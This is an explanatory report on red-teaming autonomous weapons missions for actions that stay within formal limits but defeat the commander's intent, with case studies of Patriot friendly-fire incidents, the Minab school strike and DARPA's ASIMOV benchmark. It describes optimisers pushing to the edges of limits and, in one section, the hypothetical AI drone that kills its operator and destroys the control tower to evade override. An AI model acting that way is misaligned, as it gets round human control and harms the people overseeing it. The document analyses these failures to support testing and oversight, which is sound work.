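# Red-teaming autonomous military missions for actions that obey every limit but defeat the commander's intent

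## Mission limits, commander's intent and what a red team looks for

A red team is a group of people, or a program, whose job is to find faults in a plan or system. Red-teaming an autonomous military mission means searching, before launch, for ways it could go wrong. Commanders set limits on what an autonomous system may do, and the red team here looks only for actions that would obey every limit but still defeat the purpose of the operation.

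Red-teaming is needed because of the way autonomous weapons work. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), applies the term to weapons that select targets and apply force without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Software compares sensor readings of heat, shape, movement or radar signals with a "target profile", such as the radar signature of a certain kind of vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. Armed forces already use such weapons, mostly against missiles, radars and warships and mostly away from civilians. An operator who can step in is nearly always watching, but the ICRC sees all these constraints loosening.

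Whoever launches such a weapon chooses a kind of target, often without knowing which particular object it will hit. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), by law professor Charles Trumbull, gives the example of a weapon that circles for 24 hours over 100 square miles, looking for enemy tanks. At launch, the operator does not know whether it may find a tank in an open field or one driving through a town, and so has to settle beforehand questions that a soldier on the spot could settle by looking.

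### The mission envelope

The answers to those questions make up the mission envelope, the set of formal limits within which an autonomous system has authority to act. It covers area, time, target types, weapons and permitted harm. Some of these limits come from the rules of engagement, the orders that fix when, where and against whom troops may use force. Some are compulsory. Scharre (2023) points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that US policy rules out autonomous weapons with no bounds in time or area. The ICRC wants a treaty that would also limit the number of strikes and keep these weapons out of places where civilians are present.

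Permitted harm is harder for a program to check than position, time, target profile or weapon count, which it can read straight from the system's own log. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Sari, in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, describes this as an absolute ceiling on the incidental harm that an attacker may expect to cause. But the ceiling depends on the target's military value at that moment, and software has no simple way to check whether harm is excessive. A commander who wants a limit that a program can enforce may therefore use a fixed number instead.

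### Commander's intent

Armies have long known that a list of instructions does not cover everything, so they also state the commander's intent. The US Army's manual on how commanders direct their forces, *Mission Command* (2019), defines this as a clear and concise expression of an operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants. It lets subordinates work toward that result without further orders when the plan breaks down. It should be no longer than a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. Field Marshal William Slim, whom the manual quotes, had others write his operation orders throughout the war but always drafted the paragraph stating his intention himself.

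This separation dates back to Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena, after which Prussian reformers came to accept that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The practice that grew out of this, *Auftragstaktik*, gave a subordinate a goal, resources and a time frame and left the method open. German regulations codified it in 1888. Under a US Army regulation of 1905, orders to be carried out in circumstances the writer "cannot completely forecast" should likewise stress the object and leave the means open. The Marine Corps Association's *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent* similarly argues that one major change in the situation can put the mission, the scheme of manoeuvre and the tasks out of date, while the intent stays comparatively constant.

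A human subordinate therefore works from both orders and intent, and uses the intent to correct the orders. The US Army calls this disciplined initiative. Subordinates follow their orders until they realise that the orders no longer suit the situation, and then they have a duty to act for the intent. Intent also restrains them, and Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, describe it as the guardrails on decentralised decisions.

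An autonomous system may have only the first layer, the limits. A lieutenant who notices that the next strike will black out a hospital can hold fire even though every rule permits the shot, but a machine will do so only if its programming or training makes it. Commanders can at least write down both layers. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", a document that people would prepare and sign before deployment, setting out the authorised mission types and parameters along with the commander's goals, values and risk preferences. Devitt expects such orders to be more analytical than orders for people, spelling out many more options and authorising decision paths for many different scenarios. Orders this detailed are the opposite of the one-paragraph intent, and they bring back the difficulty of 1905, because somebody has to forecast the scenarios.

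### A worked example: twelve drones and a hospital

The following mission is fictional. A commander sends out twelve armed drones under this envelope:

- Area: a box of 20 by 30 km, with a town inside it.
- Time: six hours.
- Targets: air-defence radars and missile launchers, and nothing else. The software recognises them by target profile.
- Weapons: ten, shared among the twelve drones.
- Permitted harm: for each strike, an estimate of at most two civilians killed or injured by the blast.

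The intent is to keep an air corridor open for relief flights while the town's hospital keeps working.

Suppose first that the enemy has parked launchers close to things the town depends on. The hospital has two power lines and a back-up generator. One strike destroys a launcher and a transformer on the northern line. Another brings down the southern line. A third sets fire to the depot that supplies the generator's fuel. Hardly anyone lives near any of the three sites, so the estimate for each strike is well under two casualties. The hospital could have survived the loss of any two of these supplies, but it loses power after the third strike.

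Or suppose the enemy has scattered cheap decoys that give off the right radar signals. The drones attack each one as it appears, harming no civilians, and use up all ten weapons within an hour. The real launchers then switch on, and the corridor is closed for the remaining five hours.

In the last case, the drones cause harm without using their own weapons. Silent radars are hard to find, so the drones fly low over the town to provoke the crews into switching them on. The crews do so, and the defenders fire at the drones. Missiles and debris fall on the streets around the hospital, and then on the hospital. The drones have stayed within their limits, because the harm estimate covers only their own strikes and the envelope has no minimum height.

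### Defining the object of the search

Stating exactly what these cases have in common requires two more terms. A policy is the rule, often learned, that an autonomous system uses to choose its next action from what it observes. A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in one run of a mission. One policy produces many trajectories because weather, traffic and the enemy differ from run to run.

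A compliant-but-harmful action is an action, or a series of actions, that breaks no limit in the mission envelope but defeats the commander's intent. Let A be the set of possible trajectories that break no limit, and H the set of those that defeat the intent. The red team looks for trajectories in which the system takes compliant-but-harmful actions, which are those in both sets, A ∩ H.

Membership of A is arithmetic. For a trajectory τ, write gᵢ(τ) for the quantity that limit i governs and bᵢ for its permitted maximum. Then

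A = { τ : gᵢ(τ) ≤ bᵢ for every limit i }.

For the time limit, g is the length of the run. For the harm limit, g is the largest estimate for any single strike.

No such formula exists for H. Instead, an intent judge, which can be a person, a panel or a program, has to examine each run and decide whether its trajectory violates the commander's intent. The commander is the natural judge, having known what the paragraph meant, but no commander can review a hundred thousand simulated runs, so a panel or a program has to stand in. The decision takes some care. If a thunderstorm closes the corridor, the purpose has failed but the drones did not defeat it. If the hospital loses power for forty seconds before the generator starts, two officers may well disagree about whether the run violates the intent. Any error the judge makes changes which trajectories count as part of H, and therefore what the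 red team is looking for.

Three kinds of event look similar and fall outside A ∩ H. One is malfunction. Trumbull's article for the Lieber Institute has a hypothetical weapon that recognises armoured vehicles with 99 percent accuracy but also takes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. A strike on a bus is a terrible result, but it is an error in applying the target limit, and ordinary accuracy testing is the way to find it. (The decoys sit close to this line. They are in A because the commander's limit is a target profile and the decoys match it. Had the commander written "real launchers only", the same strikes would count as misidentification.)

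Another is a plain breach, such as a drone leaving the box or firing in the seventh hour. Onboard software can catch a breach as it happens, without any information about the mission's purpose.

The third is a surprising tactic that serves the intent, and a careless red team will report it as a fault. In the US Army's account of the July 1943 parachute drop on Sicily, winds of up to 40 knots blew the paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy forces and communications lines they found nearby, and the defenders' most exaggerated reports put their numbers at ten times the real figure. Hardly any of this was in the plan, but it helped the landing succeed. Similarly, the drones could circle for six hours without firing a shot while the radar crews, afraid of being hit, keep their radars off. A count of destroyed targets would rank that run last, even though the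 relief flights get through and the hospital keeps its power.

A ∩ H also differs from the set of unlawful actions. The ICRC holds that attackers must count indirect harm, such as the effects of damage to infrastructure, wherever they could reasonably foresee it. A lawyer with a map of the power grid might well forbid the third strike near the hospital, but no lawyer would object to firing ten missiles at decoys in an empty field. A red team that looked only for unlawful acts would miss that second failure, which closes the corridor just as surely.

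### Why the limits leave gaps

The most basic reason is that people usually set limits per action, while harm accumulates across actions. With ten weapons, a limit of two casualties per strike allows an estimated total of twenty. Those harms simply add up, but in the hospital case they interact. Each of the three strikes would have no effect on the hospital if the rest of the town were intact, but together they put it out of action. A check that assesses each strike separately would therefore pass all three.

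The law has a similar gap. Lubell and Cohen (2020), in *Strategic Proportionality*, observe that each attack in a war may be proportionate while total civilian casualties become intolerable. They are writing about whole conflicts, but the same logic applies to a six-hour mission. Lawyers do sometimes assess strikes together. In an ICRC example close to the drone mission, a force that sends loitering weapons against radars as part of one attack on an air-defence system may assess the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. But this adjusts the military advantage that is weighed against civilian harm, so if it changes anything for the hospital, it makes each strike easier to justify.

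A ceiling on total harm would help, but whoever sets it still has to decide which harms to count. That leads to the second reason, which is that limits cover only the variables somebody foresaw. The commander thought of blast casualties but not of transformers, flying height or enemy debris. The ICRC requires commanders to make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and period and allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. It adds that this is feasible only under strict constraints, and that such changes are more likely when the area is larger, the operation longer or the situation faster-moving. The drones' box covers 600 square kilometres, more than twice the area in Trumbull's example, and includes a town.

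New limits work well when the danger is known. For the weapon that confuses buses with armoured vehicles, the Lieber Institute article suggests flying at night and keeping 500 feet away from schools. Both limits depend on testers having already discovered the confusion. They also have drawbacks, and a long list of such limits would eventually forbid useful surprises along with harmful ones. A minimum height over the town would prevent the third harm but might also rule out the only safe route to a launcher. The ICRC's preferred limit, that no civilians be present at all, would remove the danger to the town, but nobody could then authorise this mission.

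The third reason concerns machines that optimise. Suppose engineers build the drones' policy by maximising a score S(τ) over the trajectories in A, and suppose S counts radars and launchers destroyed, with a bonus for speed. S does not fall when civilian harm rises, so a plan with an estimate of 1.9 casualties per strike beats a plan with 0.1 whenever it destroys one more launcher. An officer may read a ceiling of two as an instruction to stay far below it, but the optimiser loses no score for any estimate up to two. In general, where the score keeps rising with a limited quantity, the best permitted plan uses as much of that quantity as the limit allows. With several such quantities, it tends to reach several limits at once. The speed bonus also leads the drones to empty their magazines on decoys in the first hour.

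A worse problem is that the harm figures are estimates and contain errors. An optimiser that compares thousands of plans and rejects those with estimates above two will keep some only because their harm was underestimated. Such plans are common near the limit, so the estimates are least reliable there.

How far plans drift toward the edges of the limits depends on the planner. Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016), in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, describe CADET, a US Army planning tool that takes a commander's outline and fills in up to 500 detailed actions under doctrinal rules. They don't claim that its plans are optimal, and a planner of that sort is less likely to push plans to the edges. Engineers can also write penalties for civilian harm into the score, but this only helps with the harms they foresee and name.

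### What the red team does

Military staffs already do something close to red-teaming. Before choosing a course of action, which is a plan a force could follow to carry out its mission, they wargame it by playing it through, move by move, against the most likely or most dangerous enemy action. Kott and colleagues report that three or four people typically take two to eight hours to do this for a division with 12,000 soldiers and over 3,000 weapons. CADET produces a detailed plan in about 20 seconds on a laptop.

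A staff wargame tests whether the plan is feasible and likely to beat the enemy. The red team for an autonomous mission suspects instead that the force's own system will do the damage while working as designed. An enemy who guesses the system's limits can still exploit them by placing decoys or parking launchers beside electrical transformers. The large number of possible runs favors simulation. Devitt suggests simulating drone swarms at high speed against many different risks, and showing people the varied results before they write the guidance for real use.

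An automated search can keep the policy fixed and vary the conditions. Adaptive stress testing does this to look for the most likely way a simulated system fails. A search can also vary the policy itself and look for behaviour that stays in A but also falls in H.

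## Case reports of military systems that did harm within their rules

Compliant-but-harmful actions happen in real operations as well as in invented examples such as the twelve drones, but few are publicly documented. One incident from the 2003 invasion of Iraq fits the definition closely. Other cases cited in debates about military AI fit it poorly, usually because somebody broke a rule or the system had false information. People took part in all the real cases, so "the system" here means a crew or staff together with their software.

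### The Tornado, March 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system whose batteries each have a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its job during the invasion was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

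Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and the navigator. The aircraft was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun its descent toward an air base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry.

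Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by characteristics such as their flight profile and their lack of response to an electronic challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it started its descent. Its IFF did not answer because of a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments may not have shown. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They challenged it, got no reply and fired.

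The Board found that the crew complied with the self-defence rules of engagement then in force. A separate US Central Command report, quoted by FlightGlobal, found that they had acted within existing procedures and rules. The Tornado's crew had also kept to the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft.

Caplin (2004), announcing the findings to Parliament as a defence minister, said that the battery had misidentified the Tornado. Misidentification normally counts as malfunction, but in this case no sensor gave a false reading. The aircraft was flying in the way the criteria described, and it did not answer. The false label came from the criteria, which were in practice the battery's target limit, just as the target profile was for the drones that fired at decoys. The error can therefore still be called a gap in the limits. In support of this reading, the Board concluded that the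 criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat, and that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

No published document states what the battery's commander wanted, but it is safe to assume that a force defending coalition troops did not want to kill a coalition aircrew. Even so, an intent judge who scored only the assigned mission of missile defence would have given the battery a pass for the night of 22 March. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their defended areas and none of the nine did any damage.

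A search could probably have found this beforehand, because the coalition had the classification criteria, the battery positions and the published return procedures. It also had good reason to expect aircraft that did not respond to IFF. The Defense Science Board reports that the encrypted form of IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board remained "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. A red team could have run a small search, simulating each return route past each battery with the aircraft's IFF switched off.

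Some of the other contributing factors would have been harder to predict, but a red team did not need to foresee them, because the criteria and the rules would have allowed the shot anyway. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wide picture of the airspace. It had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed.

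The obstacle may have been organisational. An air headquarters in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace, while a land headquarters in Kuwait commanded the Patriots. The Board noted that the Tornado might have taken a different route if the return procedures had taken into account where the batteries were and how far their missiles could reach. A team that tested only the battery or only the flight plan could easily have found nothing wrong.

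There had also been more general warnings, which Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Early studies suggested that the system's automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against ordinary aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use that mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to direct each step, and after the 1991 Gulf War the Army came to rely on automatic operation. Hawley argued for caution in 1992, without success.

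After the inquiry, the RAF's Strike Command wanted every aircraft's IFF checked with a control authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every way the equipment could fail. The Board asked for closer coordination between those who plan airspace and those who operate in it. The ministry wrote in May 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way. In the United States, the Defense Science Board called for a repair of the encrypted IFF, safe return corridors for aircraft, and an operating protocol that gave Patriot crews more control. Most of these measures make it less likely that a friendly aircraft will look like a missile, or more likely that a person will notice the mistake. The ministry's summary includes five of the British Board's twelve recommendations, and none of those five calls for narrower classification criteria.

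### The F/A-18, April 2003

Hawley reports that the Army had already made one change of its own after the Tornado's loss, putting Patriot launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before anything fired.

On 2 April 2003, a US Navy F/A-18 was returning to its carrier from near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of what followed. One Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also identified the jet as a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. Each report made the other units more confident that the jet was a missile. Two Patriot missiles destroyed the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

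In the Post's account, the command centre ordered the launch. According to Hawley, the officer in charge there wanted only to prepare and gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher immediately fires on a track that the computer has classed as a ballistic missile. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's version.

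The case fails the definition for two reasons. First, soldiers broke at least one rule, since Central Command found that they had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, though its summary did not say how. Second, Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference, which makes it a false reading and therefore a malfunction. Still, the order is a small example of how a system can follow an instruction and defeat its purpose, because the officer was trying to preserve the choice of whether to fire and the order removed it.

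The standby rule was at most eleven days old. Stepping through it once with a false track on the screen would have shown that "ready" now meant "fire". The rule was a precaution against one failure, but it helped to cause the next, so a red team needs to repeat its search after a fault it found is fixed.

(The third friendly-fire incident involving Patriot ran the other way. On 24 March the pilot of a US F-16, believing that a Patriot radar had targeted the aircraft, fired at it and damaged it. Nobody was hurt.)

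### The school at Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 156 deaths, including 120 children, while *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials.

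The fullest account of the causes is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images suggest that walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017, and by 2018 there were play markings on the ground. One US analyst logged changes to the site as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Guard facility. That entry went into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command software for the US military, which recommended the site as a target for the first day.

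The staff had little time to catch the mistake. The order for an overwhelming opening attack meant more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and Maven had shortened work on target lists from hours to several minutes. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, leaving one of ten people at Central Command. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site, because such reviews, though routine by then, were not compulsory. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts.

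Sources disagree about how much AI was to blame. According to O'Connor, press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Officials cited by the Los Angeles Times say some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that re-checks the intelligence behind a target. Former military officials cited by Military Times blame people and stale data.

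Maven also uses Anthropic's model Claude. Military Times reports that it ranks targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Manson and Chang in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* that the company did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Amodei said that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, and he thought the company's principle that a human makes the final decision had been followed.

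The Pentagon has not publicly settled any of this. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the department planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. O'Connor found it still unreleased on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* gives the category of war crime as indiscriminate attack.

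Minab is probably not a compliant-but-harmful action, because the failure was a wrong target list rather than a gap in the limits. One way to distinguish the two is to correct all the false information the system had and check whether the same limits would still allow the strike. If the database had correctly listed the Minab target as a school, any lawful target limit would have forbidden the attack. In the F/A-18's case, correcting the false information would have removed the missile track from the screen. In the Tornado's case, the readings were true and the criteria still allowed the shot.

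The two failures also need different searches. A simulation built from the targeting database would have shown a Guard facility at the site in Minab, so a red team could have run any number of missions in it without finding the school. Checking the entry against recent images or the school's own website would have been far more useful. A red team can also plant false entries and see how far they get before someone stops them. This tests the staff and its procedures more than the mission envelope, but it was the relevant test for this strike.

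The wider campaign may fit the definition better than the school case does. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, says the targeting systems mainly serve to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders confused speed and scale with victory. US forces had hit 13,000 targets by early April, and in July their commander reportedly said the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking US forces in November. This resembles a mission that scores well on targets destroyed but doesn't achieve its purpose. But it is one analyst's reading of a war with many other causes of failure.

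### The drone that did not kill its operator

The best-known story of this kind describes an event that never took place. On 1 June 2023, the Guardian reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. The source was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) retells his account. The drone earned points for destroying air defences, but a human operator sometimes refused it permission to fire, so it killed the operator. When its instructions forbade that, it destroyed the control tower that the operator used to override it.

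A day later, an Air Force spokesperson denied that any such simulation had taken place. Hamilton said it was a thought experiment and that the Air Force would not need to run it to realise the outcome was plausible. The story is one officer's opinion about what such a drone might do, so it adds nothing to the evidence.

Even as fiction, the story is a poor example of harm within the limits, because an envelope that allowed attacks only on air defences would forbid a strike on the operator or the tower.

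Wood says that if the story of a drone firing on its operator had been true, it would have been an ordinary test result. Tests exist to find unwanted behaviour, and such a drone would fail the Pentagon's review and go back for more work. Wood also worries that public outrage at such findings teaches developers to hide them. In 2007, six F-22 fighters lost most of their computer systems when they crossed the International Date Line. Wood suggests that a manufacturer that knew of such a fault and feared for its project could keep the aircraft away from the line.

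This is a good reason to look for such behaviour and not to punish people who find it, but it doesn't show that tests usually find it in time. Repeated exercises had revealed Patriot's weak identification friend or foe (IFF), and the system was still used in war with that weakness.

### Why the cases give no rate

The well-documented Tornado case proves that the failure exists, but how often it happens is much harder to work out. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the invasion and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. Hawley counts the same two losses against Patriot's 11 engagements, which makes almost one in five. The Defense Science Board counts every occasion on which one of 60 Patriot units might have observed a friendly aircraft, and puts the opportunities in the millions. Each calculation uses a different denominator, and only one of the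 two losses fits the definition of the failure.

The known cases are also a skewed sample, because investigators examined them only after a pilot or many schoolchildren had died. Near misses leave little trace, and Hawley has only anecdotes of close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991. A force that wasted its missiles on decoys in an empty field might never open an inquiry. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that nobody can say whether AI tools are making things better or worse without assessing the effects of the operations that involve them. Estimating how often such failures occur would require assessing ordinary missions in the same way, including those that seemed to go well.

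Investigators also rarely publish the limits that were in force. The UK summary calls Patriot's criteria "very broad" but gives no speeds, angles or heights. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary on the F/A-18, and the summary did not identify the procedure the soldiers had violated. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a system stayed within its limits, and even for the Tornado they have to rely on the investigators' conclusion.

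## Experiments on judging whether an action fits the commander's intent

A search for actions that obey every limit but cause harm depends on how well its judge can tell whether an action fits the commander's intent. The best evidence on how well officers grasp that intent comes from an experiment with four US Army battalions. Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer who taught behavioural science at West Point, described it in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000).

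Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The order was adapted from a real training scenario. The commander and staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write theirs and brief them back. They knew only that the battalion was practising how to write orders.

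Shattuck's study then gave the company commanders two situation reports in which events departed from the plan. In one, the companies could not complete their tasks but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The intent statement contained enough information to guide the choice in both cases. Each battalion commander said what the company commanders ought to do, the company commanders separately said what they would do, and the battalion commander compared the answers.

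This produced 32 decisions. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of them, or 53 percent, as matching their intent. Shattuck counted only 11, or 34 percent. In three of the other six, the company commander had misread the situation and chose the right action by luck. In the remaining three, the action differed substantially from what the battalion commander had wanted, but he accepted it because the company commander was thinking along the right lines.

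The company commanders had served under their battalion commander for anywhere from a week to 21 months, but longer service together did not seem to help. Those whose decisions matched their commander's went back to the intent statement, and the rest mostly ignored it. Some kept to their assigned task even when events nearby put the whole operation at risk. Others understood a doctrinal term such as "delay" differently from their commander.

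The 32 decisions came from only 16 officers, so they may not be independent. Even if they were, the observed 34 percent would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 52 percent.

The statements of intent may be part of the problem. Shattuck quotes one by a brigade commander that consists mostly of instructions to each unit. When a subordinate later asked for clarification, the commander explained in a few spoken sentences what mattered most, and Shattuck thought this explanation expressed the intent more clearly. A judge with only the written version would have checked whether each unit did its task.

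### What the match rate means for a panel

An intent judge only has to decide whether a finished run fits the intent, which is easier than coming up with an action, as Shattuck's company commanders had to. The match rates therefore don't measure how often judges would be wrong, and a panel of officers would probably do better. But the panel would work from the same kind of paragraph, and in almost half the cases a trained officer from the same battalion read that paragraph and chose an action the commander did not accept.

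Suppose a simulator produces 1,000 runs of the twelve-drone mission, all within the envelope, and the commander would call 20 of them violations of intent. The table assumes that a judge is equally likely to misjudge harmful and harmless runs, and that panel members err independently. The 53 percent figure is Shattuck's match rate, used as a pessimistic case, and the 80 percent figure is invented.

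| Judge | Violations found | Violations missed | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer, right 53% of the time | 11 | 9 | 461 |
| Majority of three such officers | 11 | 9 | 446 |
| One officer, right 80% of the time | 16 | 4 | 196 |
| Majority of three such officers | 18 | 2 | 102 |

Even the officer who is right 80 percent of the time flags 212 runs, of which only 16 are real violations, because harmless runs outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1. Taking the majority verdict of three such officers is much more accurate, but a majority hardly helps when the judges are close to guessing. The gain is also smaller in practice than in the table, because officers who attended the same schools and read the same paragraph are likely to misread it in the same way. If they always agree, three officers are no more accurate than one.

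False findings waste the commander's time, but someone can recheck them. A missed violation goes into the record as a clean run, which makes the mission look safer than it is.

### The test-oracle problem

Software engineers have long had the same difficulty, which they call the test-oracle problem. An oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output is right. A tester can easily check a program that sorts a list by comparing each item with the next. But if a program predicts the climate in fifty years, nobody has the right answer to compare with. Running more tests does not make up for a bad oracle, so a tester could feed the climate program ten million inputs and learn little more than whether it crashes.

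Engineers usually use partial oracles. They check properties that any correct answer must have, or change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect. For the drones, the simulator can record whether the hospital had power and whether the corridor was open. The red team can mirror the map, rename the units and check that the judge gives the same verdict. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) likewise scores language models in simulated wars by counting the civilian targets they choose, since strategic decisions rarely have one right answer.

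A property check has the same weakness as a limit in the envelope, because somebody has to think of the property first.

### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has tried to build a much more complete oracle. Its solicitation, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), invited bids for a two-year effort to measure the "ethical difficulty" of a military scenario and an autonomous weapon's readiness to perform in it. The programme does not fund weapons or the software that controls them.

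Bidders had to start from the Pentagon's five principles for AI, under which it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They would break each principle down into attributes, then behaviours, and finally observables, which are quantities a tester can read from the simulation or the weapon's software. They would also build a simulator that generates what cameras, lasers and radar would pick up. The software under test would connect to the simulator through "test ports", which expose its intermediate reasoning as well as its decisions.

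In the solicitation, DARPA gave no formula for ethical difficulty and left the scoring to the bidders. It described difficulty mainly by listing what should make scenarios harder from one round to the next: larger forces, weaker communications, changes in the rules of engagement, and enemy deception. The second year could add bystanders close to the target, enemies who feign protected status, and orders that pose a dilemma under the law of war.

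DARPA calls adherence to the commander's intent a key facet of the programme, but the detailed plan lists it as one of eleven suggested observables for the decision to engage, alongside the rules of engagement, the no-strike list and the collateral damage estimate. Software can check a target against a no-strike list, but the solicitation does not explain how to measure intent.

DARPA set numerical targets for the benchmark's coverage and repeatability, but none for its agreement with human judges. Coverage, the share of scenarios that the benchmark can assess, had to reach 80 percent in the first year and 95 percent in the second. Repeatability had to rise from 68 to 95 percent. In DARPA's example, a benchmark that gives the same score to 30 of 50 nearly identical scenarios has a repeatability of 60 percent. A benchmark that gave all 50 the same wrong score would therefore have a repeatability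 of 100 percent. However, DARPA planned for an advisory group on ethics, law and society to review the results from a human point of view.

In December 2024, DARPA announced seven contracts, with CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, the RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales (UNSW) (DARPA, 2024). The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, called the work "wildly aspirational" and admitted that nobody knew whether it was possible. CoVar's approach deals with intent most directly. According to Space Daily, its software, GEARS, will represent scenarios and the commander's intent as knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts that both people and programs can read, and use them to rate ethical challenge. UNSW is working with Arizona State University on what ASU News calls "Adversarial Generative Ethics" (*ASU researchers awarded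 DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*).

Little has been published since. DARPA's *ASIMOV* page lists no results. Two papers by funded teams show how such a benchmark might work, although neither mentions the programme.

### What a working benchmark measured

In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark that closely follows the ASIMOV plan. They credit DARPA funding, and several of them work at Kitware or Duality Robotics, both of which Duality AI (2025) announced as ASIMOV partners. They turned the five principles into 135 observables. A user describes a scenario in plain language, including ranges such as one or two vehicles 20 to 40 metres away, and a language model converts the description into settings for thousands of simulated variants.

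A table for each observable rates conditions on a scale from 0 to 100. For spotting vehicles, the conditions are time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. The ethical difficulty of a run is the lowest of these ratings, so a high flight in light rain counts as easy. The rule is cautious because a system gets credit only for the easiest condition it faced. But in this example, the score measures how hard the vehicle is to see. The drone mission's hardest moral question, whether to hit a third supply line, could come up even in clear daylight.

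A system can score higher by failing an observable, so its score needs to be read alongside a separate "confidence" figure. If the system passes an observable, it receives the observable's difficulty as its score. If it fails, the observable is left out of the score and lowers the confidence figure. The score one level up is the minimum of the remaining scores. In the paper's example, a system that passes observables with difficulties of 30 and 80 scores 30. If it fails the easier one, its score rises to 80 and its confidence falls to 50 percent.

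Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone that searches an area and reports military equipment such as a mobile radar. Across 215 configurations, it recognised objects well and usually completed its task, but it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy scenarios. They conclude that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be present.

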